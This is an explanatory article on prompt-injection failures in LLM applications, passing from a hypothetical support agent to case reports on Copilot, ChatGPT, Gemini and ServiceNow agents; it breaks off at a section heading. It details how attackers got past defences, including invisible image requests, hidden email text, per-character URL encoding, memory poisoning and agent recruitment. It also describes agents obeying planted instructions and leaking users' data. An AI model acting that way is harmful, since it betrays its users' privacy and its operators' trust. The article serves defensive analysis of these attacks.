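# Why LLM applications fail: application trust decisions and the mixing of instructions with data

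## How an LLM application is built and where it decides whom to trust

An LLM application is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) and connects it to data, tools, users and output paths. Examples include customer-service chatbots, office copilots that summarise a person's mail and assistants that edit code. The model takes a sequence of text and continues it. Ordinary software around the model handles everything else, such as looking up an order, storing last week's conversation or sending a message. When the model chooses the actions and the software carries them out over several steps, developers call the application an agent.

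The best-known security failure of LLM applications is prompt injection, in which text makes the model act against the instructions of those entitled to direct it. The author of that text may not have an account on the system, since sending an email that someone's assistant later summarises can be enough. People disagree about how far such failures come from the model and how far from the application around it. The answer affects who must fix them, because often one company trains the model and another connects it to a customer database and a mail server.

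### The parts of a support agent

One example is an online shop that sells kitchen appliances. Customers write to it through a web form or by email, and each message becomes a ticket. Employees read the tickets in a console, which is a web page with a button beside each ticket that hands it to an LLM agent. The agent can read the ticket, search other tickets, look up and change customer records, send email, and write a reply that the console displays.

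The shop rents access to the model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and sends it text over the internet at each step. The text begins with the system prompt, a page or two in which the shop's developers describe the agent's job: be polite, offer a replacement for goods damaged in transit, never tell one customer about another. The model learned nothing in training about this shop's customers, so the application has to fetch the relevant text by searching old tickets and the customer database, a step called retrieval. Tools are functions that the model may request. They usually call the programming interfaces of the shop's existing systems, and OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds that where an old system has no such interface, a model can operate its screens as a person would.

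Memory is text that the application saves from one run and inserts into a later one, such as a note that a customer prefers phone calls. Credentials are the passwords and keys that open the database and the mail server. The application holds them, and the model doesn't need to see them. In a simple build, the agent has a single database account that can read and change every customer's record, because any customer may write in. A sink is a component where model output takes effect. The shop has three: the browser that displays the reply, the database that stores a new address, and the mail server.

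*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a similar general design, with the model between a user-facing front end and a back end of databases and other services. According to the paper, the model seldom adds a new low-level flaw. It turns plain language into queries, requests or web-page code, and an older component then trusts the result. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) draws a wider boundary that includes the monitoring software and the human operators. This boundary suits the shop, where the employee at the console might catch a bad action and might also paste in the text that causes one.

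### One sequence of tokens

Before each step, the application joins the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and whatever it has retrieved into one sequence of tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model reads and writes. This sequence is the context window. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes it as "a single continuous stream of tokens" that includes the model's own earlier reasoning.

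OpenAI has published the exact message layout, called harmony, for its downloadable gpt-oss models. Each message consists of a special start token, a header giving the message's role, another special token, the content, and an end token. The markers around the content are the role tags. There are five roles. System messages hold settings such as the date, and developer messages hold the tool definitions and what most people call the system prompt. User messages carry requests, assistant messages carry the model's output, and tool messages carry what a tool returned. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The settings, the tool definitions, the question, the model's reasoning, its call to the weather function and the function's result follow one another in a single string, and the model continues from the end of it.

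The roles also set the priority of conflicting instructions, which runs from highest to lowest as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Ye and colleagues describe the tool tag as marking outside content that the model should read but never obey. But the model only learned to follow this ranking in training. Nothing in the token sequence prevents it from acting on a sentence inside a tool message, in the way that a locked file keeps out a user without the password, whatever the user writes. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt.

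The application sets the tags. In the May 2024 version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) specified that the role of a message always comes from the application and never from the model. The same passage gave the user role two purposes, the input of end users and "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The builders therefore choose each tag, without input from the person who wrote the text. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a tool's result in the company's interface goes back in a message whose role is "user", inside a block marked as a tool result. A stranger's ticket retrieved by a tool and an employee's request therefore both carry the "user" role, and only the tool-result label distinguishes them.

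Vendors' advice on labels differs too. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* tells developers to put third-party text only in tool results, where its Claude models have been trained to treat instructions sceptically, and never in the system prompt or plain user text. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns that untrusted text in developer messages gives an attacker the most control, and recommends user messages instead. The harmony ranking places user messages above tool results, so a developer who follows OpenAI's advice gives the ticket a higher rank than one who follows Anthropic's. The two pages address somewhat different set-ups, since OpenAI's concerns variables that a workflow inserts into its prompts. Both keep untrusted text out of the top ranks, but the shop's developers have to choose among the lower ones themselves.

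### A harmless ticket

Suppose a customer named Ana Okafor reports a kettle with a cracked lid. She asks for a new lid, says she has moved, and gives her new address. An employee presses the button.

The application sends the model the system prompt, the list of tools and a short user message containing the ticket number. The model replies with a tool call, a block of structured text containing the name of the ticket-reading function and the ticket number. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own". The application's code takes the name and number from the block, runs the database query with the shop's credentials and appends the result to the sequence. It then sends the whole sequence back, including the earlier messages, and the model continues. This repeats until the model stops for a reason other than a tool call, usually because it has finished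 its answer.

On the second pass, the model requests similar tickets and receives three, all from customers with cracked lids. In one, an employee has noted that the manufacturer replaces cracked lids for free. On the third pass, the model requests Okafor's record. On the fourth, it requests a change of address, and the application writes the new address to the database. On the fifth, it requests an email telling her that a free lid will follow. On the sixth, it writes a summary for the employee, with a reminder to post the lid, and the browser displays the summary.

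Some tools run outside the application's code. Anthropic, for example, runs web search and web page fetching on its own servers, and one request may trigger several searches before the application receives any response. When a builder turns on such a tool, text from the open web enters the context window without first passing through the builder's code.

The agent handled Okafor's ticket as the shop intended, which meant letting a sentence from a member of the public change a row in the shop's database. This makes a support agent a harder case than an assistant that only summarises documents. In a sample policy for a research assistant, Anthropic tells the model to treat instructions in retrieved content as "information to report, not commands to follow". A support agent that applied this strictly would not have changed Okafor's address, so the shop has to decide which of a stranger's requests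 the agent may fulfil. A trust decision is a choice by the builders about whose text may influence which action, and with whose permissions. Builders can make one without noticing, just by connecting a tool.

### Where a stranger's text can gain influence

By the sixth pass the context window held the words of at least four members of the public: Okafor and the three earlier customers. With memory switched on, and with an employee who sometimes types extra requests, the shop's agent has these ways in:

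| Where the text sits | Who can write it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket and its attachments | Anyone who can fill in the form or send an email | Result of reading the ticket |
| Other tickets | Any earlier customer, known or unknown | Result of a search |
| The customer record | The customer (name, address, delivery notes) and the staff | Result of a lookup |
| Saved notes | The model, on the basis of earlier tickets | Inserted at the start of a later run |
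| The employee's own request | The employee, who may paste text from elsewhere | User message |

Old tickets are the least obvious of these. They come from people neither Okafor nor the employee has dealt with, and the search returns them because they resemble her complaint. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, call this delivery passive because the attacker leaves the text somewhere and relies on retrieval. Delivery is active when the attacker sends the text to the application, as with an email that an assistant processes, and user-driven when the attacker gets a person to paste it in. They add that a model that can read images can also take in instructions from one, where an employee might not see them.

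Each call also resends the earlier messages, so a sentence that arrived with the ticket at the start is still in the model's input when it fills in the email's address on the fifth pass. With memory, text can persist for days. Greshake and colleagues point out that an application that saves conversations may save hostile text along with them, and a later run on somebody else's ticket then starts with that text in its input. Hostile text can also reach memory without passing through the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian construct a scenario in which a forged request from a victim's logged-in browser writes directly to the agent's memory.

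According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The shop's mail server can send a customer's record to an outside address, which is exfiltration, the sending of private data to a place an attacker can read. The database will accept a delivery address whether it is true or false. The browser can also be a sink if the console treats the reply as web-page code. A script in the model's output can then run in the employee's browser with the employee's login, a pattern that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian trace to unsafe display by the front end.

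### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is direct when the person using the application writes the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in content that somebody asked the model to process. Anthropic distinguishes the two by whether the attacker is the user or a third party who uses a web page, an email or a document to attack an application whose user is honest. At the shop, the employee is the user, so a hostile ticket is an indirect injection. If the shop puts the same agent behind a chat window on its website, the customer becomes the user, and the same words typed there are a direct injection.

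Preamble reported prompt injection privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The weakness became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. A day later, Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) confirms this order of events. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

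Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, a term Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use only for getting a model to violate its safety policies. A jailbreak can be the goal of an injection, but many injections have other goals, such as stealing data or misusing a tool. For example, a model has no general reason to refuse to write an email containing a customer's name and address, but the email does harm if it goes to the wrong person.

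### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for a related problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the staff had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

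A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority. According to Hardy, the fault was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources (the customer who started it and the permission on its own directory) and could not specify which one it was using for each file.

The shop's agent is in the compiler's position because it acts on a request in a ticket using the shop's database account. A tool call in Anthropic's interface consists of an identifier, the tool's name and the input. None of these fields records whose words led to the call, so a request for a customer's record looks the same to the application whether the employee's click or a line in an old ticket prompted it. An agent that reads a private mailbox has the same weakness. OpenAI describes an email that misleads an agent into finding the user's bank statements and sharing them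 with the sender, using access that the user had granted for a different task.

David C considers the comparison limited because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but can only reduce the risk and impact of confusion in a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler correctly distinguished file names from commands, but used the wrong permission when it carried out the customer's request. A model can make that error and can also misidentify which sentences are requests.

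### Why blame is hard to assign

Hardy could not blame the lost bills on any particular line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when somebody granted the compiler the extra permission. To foresee this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

An injected instruction usually leads to an action only if the model obeys it and the application lets the model carry it out. If the shop's model ignores the hostile line, the ticket goes through as usual. If the model obeys but has no mail tool and no access to other customers' records, an employee just sees a strange reply on the screen. Because both conditions are necessary, the shop's developers and the model's maker can each blame the other with good reason. Others may be involved too, such as an administrator who connected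 the mail tool months after the developers finished, much as the staff at Tymshare added a permission to a working compiler.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a test application called TicketOracle and ran five attack scenarios on it with seven models. They found that susceptibility varied substantially between models, and concluded that the flaw is in the architecture but the chance of a successful attack depends heavily on the model. TicketOracle is a single, purpose-built application, so the pattern may not hold for every product. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that the application also affects the risk, because the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

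Authors define prompt injection in ways that assign blame differently. Anthropic describes it as an attempt to make Claude ignore its guidelines or the developer's instructions, which treats it as something that happens in the model. David C describes it as something developers do when they join their own instructions to untrusted content and then treat the response as if a robust boundary had separated the two. Willison noted the same habit in 2022, when he observed that people were building products on GPT-3 by gluing strings together.

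A model may also obey a hostile instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. OpenAI reports that a 2025 email attack on ChatGPT worked in 50% of tests in which the user made a particular request. Even if each hostile ticket has only a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. The model's maker could fairly call a 1% rate a great improvement, but the shop would still have to deal with the attacks that succeed.

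Part of the answer is to limit what a misled agent can do. OpenAI compares the agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, and has other systems cap the amount. But limits can also keep useful information from the agent. If the shop had confined the agent to the records and tickets of the customer who wrote in, no old ticket could have influenced it, but it would not have found out that the manufacturer replaces lids for free. The more reliably a model resists hostile text, the more access a builder can reasonably give it, so the quality of the model matters even to those who blame the application.

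### Five questions for any case

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang ask of each weakness where in the life of a system it arises, which trust boundary failed, what authority the model had and how the defences should combine. For single incidents, a narrower set is enough:

1. Where did the text enter?
2. Whose authority did the action use?
3. Where did the result leave?
4. Which trust decision joined these?
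5. What did the fix change?

Suppose a later ticket leads the shop's agent to email Okafor's record to the person who wrote the ticket. The ticket's text entered through the public form and reached the model as a tool result. Other cases may involve no hostile text. OpenAI notes that a model can send a tool more private data than the user intended, even without an attacker.

The agent used the shop's database account for the lookup and its mail account for the email. The ticket's writer had access to neither. If the agent could have read only what the writer could read, following the ticket's instructions would have disclosed nothing new. The record left through the mail server here, but in a real incident it might leave through a link, a web request or a public comment.

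The trust decision is the least visible item because no log entry records it. Here, the shop decided that an agent that reads tickets from anyone may also look up any customer and write to any address. Each of the three permissions has a good reason behind it, and the shop may have granted them at different times. Reviewers looking for the decision should therefore examine the permissions together, since they could approve all three if they checked each tool separately.

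To fix the leak, the model's maker might train the model to resist that kind of text, which makes attacks succeed less often but leaves the shop's permissions unchanged. The shop might screen tickets before the model reads them. It might restrict lookups to the customer who wrote the ticket, which prevents this particular leak from recurring even if the model obeys everything in the ticket. Or it might require an employee to approve each email, which moves the decision to a person who may be in a hurry. The shop cannot retrain a model that it rents, and the model's maker cannot rewrite the shop's code, so the choice of fix is good evidence of what the repairer could change but weaker evidence of where the fault lay.

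## Case reports: assistants that leaked private data

Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers reported flaws in general-purpose assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Each flaw let an outsider obtain data that the assistant's user could read but the outsider could not. The assistants leaked the data while doing ordinary tasks, such as searching a mailbox or listing the day's meetings. The cases differ mainly in how the data got out, and most of the published fixes address that step.

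### How displaying an answer can leak data

Many chat applications let the model write in Markdown, a notation that display software turns into headings, links and images. To show an image, the browser requests it from the web address given in the answer, without asking the reader. A web address can contain almost any text. If the model writes a customer's phone number into the address of an image, the browser sends that number to the server, where whoever runs it can read the number in the log. This works even if the image doesn't exist. A link can carry data in the same way, but the browser sends it only when somebody clicks the link.

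Such a leak involves no tool call, so an application without an email tool or web access can still send data out. The builders made a trust decision when they let the display load any address the model wrote, though it is easy to mistake this for a layout decision.

Willison (2025) wrote that people had already seen this pattern of data theft "in a dozen different products". He says the theft is possible when a system has access to private data, reads hostile text, and has some way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

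### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's data. Its sources include the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), written at Aim Labs, then the research department of the security company Aim Security. Only employees can open Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot could retrieve that email into the same context window as internal documents.

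The attack had to get past several of Microsoft's defences, including a classifier designed to recognise injected instructions before they reach the model. The researchers' email never mentioned an AI system, and its instructions read as though they were meant for the employee. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect because ordinary business mail is full of requests.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the removal code missed some of the less common ways of writing a link in Markdown. The employee would still have had to click such a link. However, the code had the same gap for images, which load without a click.

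The next obstacle was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which lists the sites from which the browser may load things such as images. The researchers' server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. One of them, belonging to Teams, would fetch any outside address included in a request. The browser therefore contacted the Teams service, as the policy allowed, and the Teams service contacted the researchers' server with the private data in the address. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal sites, and required the employee to accept an invitation, which the Teams version did not.

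Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" for this reason, though the employee still had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. The researchers made retrieval more likely by writing a long email that touched on many everyday workplace topics. They also got Copilot not to cite the email as a source, so the employee had little reason to suspect it. The attack could expose anything in the context window, including earlier conversation and retrieved files, but not documents that Copilot had not retrieved.

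In terms of the five questions, the text entered by email, the retrieval used the employee's own access, and the data left through an image request. Ravia calls the underlying trust decision an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions when someone with fewer permissions starts it, which closely resembles Hardy's compiler. Microsoft had let outside mail and internal documents contribute to the same answer and let that answer load images.

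Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the flaw's identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* quotes the advisory, which describes "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Customers did not have to do anything, and there was no evidence of malicious use.

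It is less clear exactly what Microsoft changed. In *EchoLeak*, a case study based entirely on public material, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that Copilot now strips the less common links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that the patches "reportedly" introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. The stripping filters input and the options restrict which text may contribute to an answer, but neither changes the model. Reddy and Gujral do not report whether the Teams service, which made the leak automatic, still fetches outside addresses on behalf of Copilot's page.

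The paper also rates possible defences against each step of the attack. It favours strict limits on the addresses that a page may load, and it rates a default of using only internal sources as insufficient to stop the zero-click leak. Elsewhere, however, it says that EchoLeak "fails by design" if the assistant never uses mail from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. The ratings are judgments, as there were no experiments. The "fails by design" claim is easier to defend, because an email that never enters the context window cannot influence the answer.

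Customers could have done little to prevent the attack. Ravia writes that, to his team's knowledge, no administrator's configuration would have stopped it, although Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames a setting. If Ravia is right, Microsoft made the decision that allowed the attack.

### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory

EchoLeak worked only if the hostile email was in the context window when the employee asked a question. Johann Rehberger, who publishes as Embrace The Red, had already shown in 2024 how an attacker could avoid that limit. His attack, described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, used the memory feature of ChatGPT's macOS app.

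An untrusted web page or document could lead ChatGPT to save a note chosen by the attacker. The application then supplied the note to later conversations, even after the user had closed the page. The note caused the model to include an image in its answers, and the image's address carried everything the user typed and every reply to the attacker's server. Candid.Technology reports that the image was invisible.

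The planted text entered through a page that the user had asked ChatGPT to read. It used the app's access to the user's conversations to steal data, which was sent out when the app displayed an image. The trust decision was to let third-party text write to a store that the application later treated as the user's own. Saved preferences and planted notes looked the same in later chats, and telling them apart would have required provenance, a record of where each piece of text came from.

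In late 2023, OpenAI introduced a service called url_safe to stop images from leaking data. It checks whether an address is safe to display. But the check ran in the app on the user's device, which according to Candid.Technology left the iPhone app, and later the macOS and Android apps, exposed. The memory feature then made this gap much more useful to an attacker, because one malicious page could now affect every later chat.

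TechSpot writes that OpenAI at first closed Rehberger's report as a "safety" matter, not a security one. OpenAI changed the app after he returned with a working demonstration of the data theft. The two responses fit the two parts of the attack. Planting a false note can look like fooling the model, which companies often treat as a quality problem, but sending a copy of the user's conversation to a stranger's server is plainly a breach.

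Vulcan Cyber identifies the fixed version as 1.2024.247, which stopped planted notes from sending conversations out through that image. It also quotes Rehberger's warning that a website or untrusted document could still "store arbitrary memories", which could affect later answers.

The url_safe check also had gaps. In a later Embrace The Red post, *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reports that some bypasses he had disclosed in October 2024 still worked. One approved domain belonged to a cloud storage service, where anyone can open an account and read the log of requests sent to it. EchoLeak exploited a similar weakness in Microsoft's list. A list of approved domains identifies who owns each domain, but strangers may control what happens at particular addresses on it.

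### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and a rule about links

Checking what an application displays does not prevent leaks when the assistant itself opens web pages. In 2025 the security company Radware attacked ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and reads connected accounts to write reports. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, which the user would not notice but the agent would read. When the agent read the inbox, it took private data from other messages and sent it to Radware's server.

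The request came from OpenAI's cloud and never passed through the user's browser or the employer's network. Radware stresses that local and company defences therefore could not detect it. The text had arrived by email, and the agent used the Gmail access the user had granted. OpenAI's trust decision was to let an agent that reads mail from anyone open web addresses it had composed from that mail.

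Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *ShadowLeak Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* describes the fix as a rule that ChatGPT could open a URL only exactly as it had received it. This stopped ShadowLeak because the agent could no longer add a person's name to a URL.

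Radware soon found that the rule was incomplete. In its next attack, ZombieAgent, the email supplied a set of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit. The agent spelled out the private data by opening the address for each character in turn, without altering any of them, and the attacker's server recorded the sequence. BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data* gives an example in which a nine-character name, counting the space, took nine visits.

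OpenAI's rule limited what the agent could write into an address, but the agent could still leak information through its choice of address. If an attacker can see which of n addresses an agent visits, each visit conveys up to log₂ n bits. With one address for each of 26 letters and 10 digits, that is about 5.2 bits per visit. Shortening the list slows the leak but doesn't stop it, since even two addresses can convey one bit per visit.

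Radware reported ZombieAgent in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December. According to Briefly, the agent now refuses to open links that come from emails, with exceptions such as links in a well-known public index. The new rule depends on where a link came from instead of whether the agent has changed it, so it covers many more ways of encoding data. However, it may also block an unusual link in a colleague's email that the user wants the agent to follow.

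aggregoctt's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* quotes Radware's explanation that attackers can write prompts which "technically comply with these rules", because a language model has no reliable boundary between system instructions and outside content. The missing boundary explains why the agent obeyed the email. It doesn't explain why the rule failed, since the agent kept to the rule throughout. A perfectly reliable program enforcing the same rule would have let the data through as well.

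ZombieAgent also used ChatGPT's memory to persist from one conversation to the next, as SpAIware had. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* lists another variant that could spread from one victim to others. Radware (2026) warned that the flaw "could fuel" a worm-like campaign inside organisations, which is a forecast rather than a report of an actual criminal campaign.

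### A calendar invitation and a new event

In January 2026 the security company Miggo described a leak from Gemini that involved no image or link. Gemini can read a user's Google Calendar, including event titles, descriptions and attendees, to answer questions about the day ahead. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Miggo's researchers put their instructions in the description of a calendar invitation, which anyone who knows a person's email address can send.

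The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about upcoming events. Gemini then read the invitation along with everything else and created a new event containing details of the user's private meetings. According to TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites*, Gemini gave the attacker access by adding them to the event, which Google Calendar treated like any other shared event.

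Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, says in The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) that the flaw circumvented the calendar's privacy controls. Those controls stop an outsider from opening the user's meetings, but they cannot stop the user's assistant from copying the contents into an event the outsider can see. Gemini had the user's permission to read and write to the calendar, and it did both in response to a question that required only reading.

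Google's trust decision was to let Gemini keep its permission to create events during a task that didn't need it. Least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs, suggests two narrower designs. Gemini could create events only when the user asks for one, or it could ask for approval before sharing an event with someone new. The first option requires the application to judge which task the user has set, and a single request can involve both reading and writing.

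SiliconANGLE calls the flaw "now-mitigated", which could equally describe a better-trained model, a withdrawn permission or a new confirmation step. This case therefore doesn't show which kind of repair worked.

### A package service shared between ChatGPT accounts

Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point Research reported another way for data to leave ChatGPT on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment meant to keep each user's work separate from everyone else's. These containers had no direct connection to the internet. But code often depends on packages written by other people, so OpenAI let the containers fetch packages from an internal service running JFrog Artifactory.

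Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact one another, but they could all contact this service. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials inside each container let code download files and also change a stored file's properties, which are short labels attached to it. Check Point wrote a test label from one account and read it from another. The researchers compared the result to a clipboard shared between containers that should have been separate.

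To expose anyone's mail through the clipboard, the attacker first had to plant an instruction in the victim's session, for instance through a shared conversation, a copied prompt or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else). The session then carried out a hidden task alongside the visible one. It fetched a command from the service, read the user's Gmail through the connection the user had already set up, and left the result in a label for the attacker to collect. The attacker could reply with another command, which an image request would not have allowed.

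eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) notes that the hidden task ran with the session's existing permissions, so an account with no connected apps had less to lose. The user could have noticed one sign. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), a small label reading "Talked to Gmail" appeared in the answer, but only after ChatGPT had read the mail.

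TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a flaw that was half conventional permission error and half planted instruction. Downloading a package does not require the right to edit labels, and Check Point's test of the permission error with two accounts did not depend on misleading a model. The planted instruction worked because the session could use the Gmail connection without the user approving each reading. The article reports that Check Point named the flaw "coerced insider", which emphasises the persuaded agent rather than the permission error.

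OpenAI retired the internal service, which closed the channel regardless of what an attacker might write, although Mynavi News points out that the broader risk of attackers misusing an agent's permissions remains. The same research group had already found another way out of the same kind of environment. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (March 2026) describes a path from a supposedly isolated runtime to the public internet.

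### Which repairs closed a path

A fix closes a path for leaking data if data cannot leave that way even when the model does everything the attacker wants. Other fixes block only some forms of an attack, so a different form can still use the path.

| Case | How the data left | What the repair changed | Effect on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Browser loaded an image through a Microsoft service | Filter on links and images in outside content; reported options to exclude such content | Unclear |
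| SpAIware | macOS app loaded an image | Address check in the app | Closed, except for unsafe addresses on the approved list |
| ShadowLeak | Agent opened an address containing data | Rule against altering addresses | Still open to finished addresses |
| ZombieAgent | Agent opened finished addresses in sequence | Rule about where links come from | Much narrower |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Gemini created an event that the attacker could see | Not specified | Unknown |
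| Check Point flaw | Session wrote labels in a shared service | Service retired | Closed |

Loaded images and opened links both leak data by sending a request to a server that the attacker can observe. Builders can restrict these requests by controlling which addresses the application may contact. Blocking every unknown address could still leave writable shared records open, such as the calendar event and the label, because the attacker needs no outside server and can read them later through access that the service provides for legitimate reasons.

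Security Point Break (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that reduces leaks by restricting how ChatGPT interacts with external systems. It addresses many leak paths at once but removes features that some users want. Its protection depends on which systems count as external. The package service was inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, so a builder listing external connections might well have left it out.

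None of the publicly described repairs for the Copilot and ChatGPT cases changed the model. Unlike the shop with the support agent, OpenAI trains its own models, so it could have responded to all four ChatGPT reports with more training alone. Instead, it added address checks and link rules and shut down a service. This suggests that OpenAI did not consider training sufficient to stop these leaks, though it may also have retrained its models without announcing it. It could also have chosen these repairs for speed, since a company can often change a link rule faster than it can train and test a model.

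### What case reports cannot show

Researchers demonstrated all six attacks, and none of the reports documents a theft by criminals. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Outsiders can do little to check such a statement, because the evidence would mostly be in the company's own logs. Victims would also have trouble noticing an attack. EchoLeak could look like a broken image, and ShadowLeak left no trace in the user's browser.

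Criminals have stolen chatbot conversations by simpler means than prompt injection. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they have published browser extensions, or altered existing ones, that copy people's chats without consent. These extensions don't need to mislead a model. The absence of known thefts by prompt injection could therefore mean that such attacks are hard to carry out, that they go unnoticed, or that thieves have easier options.

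Four of the six attacks concern ChatGPT, but this does not show that ChatGPT is less secure than Copilot or Gemini. Radware's *ZombieAgent* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so a researcher who finds a flaw there can expect attention. Reports also usually describe only the attempt that worked, though a team might have tried hundreds of emails before one got through. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate an attack success rate or compare two products fairly.

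Many of these researchers work for companies that sell protection. Ravia's post ends by recommending his company's guardrail, and Check Point's head of research told The Hacker News that organisations need "layered protection between themselves and AI vendors". Microsoft and OpenAI fixed the flaws, which is good evidence that the technical findings were sound. Claims about novelty deserve more caution. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but Willison considers it an extension of a familiar attack, and SpAIware had already taken data from a released app. EchoLeak is more plausibly new in that the victim did not have to open or click anything from the attacker.

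A case report also describes only one model in one application. Aim Labs did not publish a test of the same email with a different model, or with the same model in a version of Copilot that could not load images. Either change might have stopped the leak. The report shows that the model's following the email's instructions and the permissions Microsoft gave Copilot were together enough to cause the leak, but it cannot show how much each contributed.

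## Case reports: agents that handle tickets, databases and code

Some agents can change records, run commands or publish software as well as read private data. In the ServiceNow, Supabase and Cline cases, an outsider's text reached such an agent, which could then act with permissions the outsider lacked. Researchers demonstrated the first two, while the Cline case ended in an unauthorised software release. In a fourth case, attackers stole the access tokens of a chat product called Drift without needing to mislead a model.

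### A ServiceNow ticket that enlisted a second agent

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to handle IT requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist product adds AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed that text in a ticket could lead one of these agents to recruit another. This attack, which he calls second-order prompt injection, is a form of indirect injection in which the hostile text sits in a stored field until somebody else's agent reads it.

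Costello used two agents that came with the product. One read and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records in any table of tasks. He put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. He then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description asked for the contents of a ticket the user could not open.

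When the administrator set the first agent to work on the new ticket, ServiceNow's software brought in the second agent, which copied the restricted text into the new ticket. The low-privileged user owned that ticket, so they could read the text. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

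The recruiting feature, agent discovery, works through a component called the Orchestrator. If an agent cannot finish a task alone, the Orchestrator looks for another agent that can. This requires a model that supports discovery, and the agents must belong to the same team and be marked as discoverable. All three conditions held by default, because both models that customers could choose supported discovery, and publishing agents to the same channel grouped them into a team and marked them as discoverable.

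### How authority passes from one agent to the next

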